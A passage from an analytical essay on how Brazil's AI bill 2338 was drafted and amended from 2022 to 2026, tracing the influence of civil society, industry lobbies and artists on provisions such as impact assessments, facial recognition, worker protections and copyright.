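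Finally, he argued that regulation does not oppose innovation. He said that innovation is a marathon rather than a sprint, and that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. This is plausible, but he did not estimate what compliance would cost or how much it would increase trust. Sombra, who also supported the bill, said that Brazilian developers and start-ups did not yet seem to understand its likely impact on them. Article 32 would let the authority set different requirements for small firms and start-ups, which might reduce their burden. Sombra also pointed out that the impact assessment was a company's own judgement of its product. This makes the assessment cheaper for businesses but a weaker safeguard for everyone else.

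Juliano Maranhão, another former member, made the most specific criticism. He reported that supporters of Bill 21/2020 thought the governance rules in the newer Bill 2338 could block investment, while supporters of Bill 2338 thought Bill 21/2020 was too vague to give investors legal certainty. He himself thought neither bill removed the institutional obstacles to investment in Brazil.

Maranhão was thinking mainly of foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt to particular uses. He said that developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that Brazil had to decide whether to build such models or only apply them. He asked for more flexible public procurement, public money for computing power and closer cooperation between universities and industry. The commission had discussed rules of this kind but left them out of its draft.

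Article 13 of the bill requires suppliers of general-purpose systems to include the intended uses in their risk assessment, but the bill sets no separate duties for companies that build foundation models. The timing helps explain this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before the commission voted.

Senator Gomes was frustrated that he had heard many warnings about the jurists' text but no request to change a specific point. One critic had spent five minutes telling him about a problem in the report but could not propose a solution.

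### What civil society obtained

Civil-society speakers had made more specific requests in 2022, so some can be compared with the draft. Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil and Venturini of Derechos Digitales had both asked for algorithmic impact assessments, and the commission adopted that request. The draft requires the assessment to continue throughout the system's life, but no article clearly requires it to be finished before the system is sold, so the draft only partly secures the early assessment Gomes had wanted.

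The provisions on impact assessments are also where Data Privacy Brasil had its most direct access to the drafting, through Bioni and the two researchers. But the commission said in its memorandum that it included the assessments because they were prominent in American and European regulation, so it might well have included them without any Brazilian request.

The draft partly adopted Venturini's request that public bodies consult at-risk groups before using AI. Article 21 requires a prior public consultation and hearing only for high-risk systems, and it does not specifically mention the people most at risk. The authority decides whether affected groups must take part in the impact assessment, although later updates require at least a simplified consultation.

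The commission refused to ban facial recognition in public spaces. Mendes said it had received many requests to prohibit particular uses, a large share of them from civil society. Bioni had raised two European bans with his panel in April. The draft included the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups, but replaced the one on real-time biometric identification with Article 15. This article allows the police to use such identification continuously in public spaces only if Congress first passes a specific federal law and a judge authorises the use in connection with an individual criminal case. The permitted purposes are prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, finding victims or missing people, and responding to crimes in progress.

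This resembles the judicial authorisation that Gallindo had suggested on Bioni's panel and Hartung had criticised. Still, Article 15 would work as a moratorium on this kind of policing until Congress passed the separate law. The commission justified the requirement by citing the serious danger that many contributions had described, so the campaigners seem to have influenced the text even though they did not get their ban.

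The coalition supported Bill 2338 in 2023 but kept asking for changes. In their August note, Azevedo and colleagues welcomed its combination of risk rules and rights, but thought that the provisions on facial recognition, public security, the authority and banned uses needed further work. They proposed additional principles to recognise the vulnerability of people who face automated decisions, to protect children, older people and people with disabilities, and to promote Brazil's cultural diversity. Asking for more principles seems somewhat inconsistent with the coalition's view of Bill 21/2020. They also wanted to delete the principle that decisions should be traceable, because readers might confuse it with the separate dispute over tracing private messages.

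## How Congress changed the draft, 2023 to 2026

The Senate gave Pacheco's Bill 2338 to its temporary committee (CTIA) in August 2023, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes presented a preliminary report in June 2024 and revised it in July, on 28 November, on 3 December, and on 5 December, the day the committee voted. This left people outside the committee very little time to study the final wording. The Senate's register numbers the committee's amendments up to 198, and senators filed 47 of them on 2 December. Of all the amendments, Gomes accepted 27 in full and 58 in part, with one number on both lists.

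The register gives the number and author of each amendment, but not its content. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli 2024) describes the changes more fully. Zanatta and Rielli, fellow directors of Bioni's at Data Privacy Brasil, wrote it after the committee voted and before the Senate did. They wanted the bill to pass, which is a reason for caution about their account of who lobbied for what, but less so about their description of the text.

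### From a central authority to a shared system

Under the commission's draft, the executive branch would choose a central authority to work alongside the sector regulators. In mid-2024 Gomes replaced this with a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate it, while bodies such as the Central Bank, the telecoms regulator Anatel and the health regulator Anvisa would supervise AI in their own sectors. The ANPD would also set procedures for impact assessments and make rules for activities that have no regulator. A council of regulators would issue guidelines, and a committee of scientists and other specialists would advise.

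According to Zanatta and Rielli, businesses in several industries had pushed for the sector-based approach because they did not want power concentrated in a new state agency. Zanatta and Rielli mention no evidence that businesses offered for this prediction of how such an agency would behave. Data Privacy Brasil had little reason to fight the change, because Bioni had argued in 2023 that a central authority and sector regulation were compatible. Zanatta and Rielli quoted a study he co-wrote that year to make the same point about the new system.

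The change was smaller than it sounds. The text now named the coordinating authority, but a bank would still deal mainly with its existing regulator, which is probably what the banks wanted.

### Lighter duties for high-risk systems

The version of 28 November moved away from the stricter duties on high-risk systems. Zanatta and Rielli call this a more conciliatory stance towards private interests, and Data Privacy Brasil protested publicly at the time against efforts to dilute the bill. Some of the differences between the commission's draft and the text of December 2024 are easy to compare:

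| Point | Commission's draft | Text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a system's risk before sale | Compulsory for every system | Optional |
| Right to an explanation | All systems, within 15 days | High-risk systems only, with deadlines left to the authority |
| Right to contest a decision and obtain human review | Any decision that significantly affects the person | High-risk systems only |
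| Timing of the impact assessment | No clear duty to finish it before sale | Before the system reaches the market |
| Banned uses | Three | Seven |

The first three changes favour companies. A job applicant rejected by hiring software would keep her rights, because hiring stayed on the high-risk list. A customer wrongly refused a large refund by a shop's chatbot would probably lose the right to human review that the commission had given her. Even for high-risk systems, companies would apply these rights in line with "the state of the art in technological development", a phrase that a company with an opaque model could use to justify explaining little.

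The high-risk list also became narrower in places. Several entries, such as the one on software for selecting students, now cover a system only if it is decisive for the outcome. Zanatta and Rielli's list of purposes does not include credit scoring, which the commission had listed by name. The authorities kept the power to add new high-risk uses. Zanatta and Rielli say there was pressure to weaken this power, "possibly supported by the federal government", but offer no evidence of that support.

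The Senate also strengthened parts of the draft, as the last two rows of the table show. It set an earlier deadline for impact assessments, as Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil had requested at the 2022 hearings. But companies could choose their own assessment method, as long as it covered the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the precautions and how well they worked.

Three of the four new bans covered autonomous weapons, material depicting the sexual abuse of children, and systems that predict from people's traits or past behaviour whether they will commit crimes. The fourth covered real-time facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces, but it had long exceptions.

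Senators also added guidelines for public investment in research centres, data centres and computing resources that smaller companies cannot afford. Juliano Maranhão, a former commission member, had asked for this kind of support in 2023.

### Facial recognition

The commission's Article 15 had made continuous police use of facial recognition in public spaces depend on a separate law and a judge's authorisation.

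The December text reverses the form of the rule. It bans real-time remote identification in public spaces and then lists exceptions:

- criminal investigations, if a judge has authorised the use in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means would work and the offence is not minor;
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
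- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, if the police notify a judge immediately;
- recapturing escaped defendants, carrying out arrest warrants and enforcing restrictions ordered by a court.

These exceptions apparently no longer depend on a separate law, so the ban may well restrict the police less than the commission's article did. The exception for arrest warrants looks especially broad. To find one wanted person in a crowd, a camera system has to compare everybody's face with its list, and a large city always has outstanding warrants. The text does, however, require use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible public authority must review the system's inferences.

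Data Privacy Brasil opposed this use of facial recognition throughout 2024. It is not clear who asked for the exception for warrants.

### Workers and the industrial lobby

The clearest case of a lobby changing the text concerns workers. Earlier versions had rules to contain mass layoffs and gave workers a right to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. Gomes removed both provisions on 28 November at the request of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), according to Zanatta and Rielli. Senators appear to have added them in 2024, since the draft by Bioni and his colleagues on the commission dealt with employment mainly by classifying hiring and management software as high-risk.

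The union confederation CUT and Fenadados, a federation of data-processing workers, wanted the protections, while CNI and Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation, opposed them. The attribution to CNI comes from an organisation that supported the protections, but CNI did have access to the committee. One of its lawyers spoke for its president at a public hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024, the committee's only meeting between 9 July and 28 November. None of the other speakers represented workers; they came from a Washington technology trade association, a Washington policy centre, a Brazilian law faculty and the research institute ITS-Rio.

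Senator Marcos Rogério also wanted to delete what remained of the worker provisions, arguing that they "create excessive bureaucracy and regulations that could hinder adoption". Giving workers a role in every impact assessment could slow a company down, so his concern is reasonable there. It is less convincing for the provisions that survived, under which the authorities and the Ministry of Labour only have to draw up guidelines on training, collective bargaining, safety at work and the risk of losing jobs. Gomes rejected the proposal. Neither side seems to have estimated the cost of the rules or the number of jobs they might protect.

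### Copyright

The commission's draft dealt with copyright only to protect text and data mining by research bodies, journalists, museums, archives and libraries, under certain conditions. The Senate added duties for AI companies. A developer would have to publish a summary of the protected works it used. Rights holders could forbid uses that went against their interests, and companies would have to pay them for using their work in mining, training or development. Only rights holders living in Brazil would be paid, and the amount would depend partly on the company's size. Scientific organisations, museums, public archives, libraries and schools would be exempt if they obtained the material lawfully and used it non-commercially.

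Artists campaigned for these rules. The singer Marisa Monte called for clear copyright provisions, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso, Milton Nascimento and the actor Fernanda Torres were among those who signed a letter to the senators. Marcos Rogério proposed removing copyright from the bill, citing "the complexity of the issue and the need for detailed analysis", but Gomes kept it.

Technology companies put their case more fully in the Chamber in 2025. Most of them argued that obtaining licences in advance for everything in a training set is impracticable and would prevent innovation. They preferred an electronic opt-out, in which a website's owner adds a file with instructions for automated programs not to copy the site's pages. They argued that payment should depend on what a system produces commercially, or go through a collective scheme. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências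 públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, summarise these arguments without attributing them to particular companies.

The companies are right that a model may learn from far more works than anyone could license one by one. But an opt-out makes creators responsible for protecting their works, and a musician cannot use one to protect a recording that someone else has posted on another site. The Senate's version partly avoids the licensing problem by letting rights holders negotiate as a group, though it would still need a way to measure how much each work contributed.

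### Information integrity

The final dispute was about AI's effects on public debate. Before 5 December, Article 15 allowed the authorities to consider risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism when they classified more uses as high-risk. "Information integrity" here means an environment that gives people reliable, varied and accurate information. Gomes deleted these criteria, saying freedom of expression was a fundamental value in any democracy.

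Gomes added Article 77, which leaves to separate legislation any regulation of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. In a related change, he dropped a duty on developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system. That returned this part of the text roughly to the commission's version.

The pressure to delete the information-integrity criteria may have come from Marcos Rogério. According to the register for Pacheco's bill, his amendment number 157 was the only one Gomes added to his list of accepted amendments between 3 and 5 December. The timing fits the deletion, but the number alone does not prove that the amendment concerned those criteria.

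Large social networks gained from Article 77, whether or not they had asked for it, because it largely prevents AI regulators from overseeing their recommendation systems until Congress passes another law. A serious argument for the change is that a power to treat AI as high-risk because it threatens "political pluralism" would give officials a good deal of discretion over political speech.

### The votes of December 2024

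The committee approved Gomes's text on 5 December. Zanatta and Rielli write that the vote was unanimous and that Data Privacy Brasil viewed the result "very positively". They regretted the loss of the worker protections and the information-integrity rules, but thought the bill still protected fundamental rights and asked both houses to pass it without further cuts.

The organisation had been protesting about a week earlier. The two positions are consistent if it compared the December text with what might come next rather than with the commission's draft. Senators filed another 45 amendments for the full Senate vote, and Zanatta and Rielli worried about attempts to delete the copyright articles and weaken the regulators. Much of what Bioni had defended in 2023 had also survived, including risk levels, impact assessments and the right to contest decisions made by high-risk systems.

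Gomes told the committee that he had the support of the banks' federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, Fiesp and the Rights in the Network Coalition. Zanatta and Rielli recall that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law made up of principles. By the end of 2024, important business groups had accepted risk-based regulation and won concessions on its details.

The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December. The register lists four senators who voted against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Marcos Rogério was not one of them. Gomes had rejected all the amendments still pending, and the parties withdrew their requests for separate votes on individual points, so there is no record of how senators would have voted on copyright or workers' rights.

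The vote also shelved seven other bills, including the Chamber's Bill 21/2020. The Senate sent Bill 2338 to the Chamber for review on 17 March 2025.

### The Chamber's hearings in 2025

The Chamber set up a special committee in May 2025. Its president was Luisa Canziani, who had been rapporteur of Bill 21/2020. The committee counted 12 of its meetings between May and 30 September as public hearings, although the first dealt only with its work plan.

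Data Privacy Brasil followed the hearings and counted the speakers. Rodrigues and colleagues sorted them into sectors by the affiliation on the attendance lists, calculated each sector's share at each of the 11 hearings with outside speakers, and evidently averaged those shares. A hearing with five speakers therefore counted as much as one with eight. Counting the people in the same tables gives similar results:

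| Sector | Published share | Speakers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% | 24 (33%) |
| Government | 27.7% | 21 (29%) |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14 (19%) |
| Technical and scientific community | 15% | 13 (18%) |

The published shares add up to only 97.4%. The figure for the technical and scientific community seems to be a mistake, because its reported shares at the individual hearings average 17.6%, which would bring the total to 100%. Even 17.6% is far below academia's share at the Senate's hearings.

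The study's counts depend heavily on how it categorises speakers. It counts the record industry's Pró-Música Brasil and the publishers' association SNEL as civil society. It puts Conexis, which represents telecoms companies, in civil society in one table and in the private sector in another. Only a few of the 14 civil-society speakers came from digital-rights groups, and most of the others spoke at the two hearings on copyright. No civil-society speakers appeared at four hearings, including those on competitiveness and infrastructure. The researchers acknowledge that the line between civil society and business is unclear, and did not examine whom each organisation really represented.

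The study also counted Data Privacy Brasil among the organisations, since Bioni had spoken on 10 June. The study says that it does not express the organisation's position, but its conclusion warns against giving priority to corporate views and has Data Privacy Brasil "reiterate" what Brazil's law should contain. Readers therefore have a reason to be wary of the commentary. The numbers are easier to trust, because the study lists the speakers by name and anyone can reclassify them.

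The hearings reopened several questions that the Senate had settled. Some speakers thought the ANPD would be overloaded and wanted a new regulator, while others thought it would be cheaper and legally safer to use existing bodies. Some wanted the law to treat foundation models separately from the products built on them. Business representatives asked for a "safe harbour", under which the authorities would presume that a company was complying if it followed recognised international standards. This would make compliance more predictable, but it would also give the bodies that write those standards, many of them outside Brazil, considerable influence over what the law required.

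Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division AWS, IBM and CNI sent speakers. The study reports a common business argument that regulation could raise costs and make it harder for new developers to enter the market. It counters that there are no signs that well-designed, democratic regulation harms innovation, but provides no data to support this.

### Data Privacy Brasil's proposals and Bioni's own part

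Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) asks the deputies to do more than preserve the Senate's text. In September 2025, the organisation sent their advisers a long list of suggested amendments, with the current wording of each provision beside the proposed wording.

One proposal would give people a right to object to the use of their personal data for training AI, whatever the system's level of risk. Brazil's data protection law already contains a right to object, but Data Privacy Brasil considers it ineffective in practice. The organization points out that X, LinkedIn and Meta began training AI on their users' data by default, relying on "legitimate interest", which the law accepts as a ground for processing data.

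Another proposal would define "vulnerable group", a term the bill uses but does not explain. The definition, inspired by the European Union's AI Act, covers people at greater risk of disproportionate harm because of their age, disability, race, or economic or social situation. The organisation also wanted systems built only for national defence, which the bill exempts, to respect due process and the law's principles. It asked for compulsory labels on content altered by AI and for public programmes to teach people to recognise manipulated material.

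The proposals would also stop sector regulators from making their own rules on how companies carry out impact assessments. This would undo part of the compromise that Data Privacy Brasil welcomed in December 2024. Common rules would make assessments easier to compare, although a hospital and a bank may need to look for different harms.

The organisation wrote its proposals on data governance with IDP, an institute with which Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, is affiliated. The document describes the proposals as the collective work of its research team and lists Bioni as a director, so the individual amendments show what his organisation wanted but are weak evidence of his personal priorities.

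Bioni spoke on 10 June at the first hearing with outside speakers, which covered definitions of AI and models of regulation. Mendes also spoke, along with the Ministry of Finance, the Brazilian Computer Society and two representatives of business associations. Rodrigues and colleagues removed speakers' names from the arguments they summarised, so none can safely be credited to Bioni.

### Delays in 2026

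Rodrigues and colleagues had expected the special committee's final report in December 2025. Six months later, the Chamber still had no finished text. AI was one of the main items on Congress's agenda for the second week of June 2026, as Sobreira (2026) reported in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*. But on 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* gives as one reason that Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still writing his report on the bill.

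Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This makes sense because an amended bill goes back to the Senate, which can reject the Chamber's changes, so deputies could spend months on a version that senators would then undo.

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi complained in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) that this left companies without a general AI law while they had to adapt immediately to strict rules from the electoral court. Some businesses evidently saw disadvantages in having no law as well as in having a demanding one.

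Copyright remained under discussion. At a debate in August, specialists and government representatives said that the law should protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still there on 5 November, when Caldero wrote in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) that it would make AI developers pay rights holders.

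*As prioridades de Hugo Motta na Câmara até o fim de 2026* (Panho, 2026) reports that in early December Motta promised a concentrated effort to deal with key bills before the end-of-year recess. That week the Chamber finished voting on one technology bill, a separate proposal on competition in digital markets, but it appears not to have voted on Bill 2338 by then.
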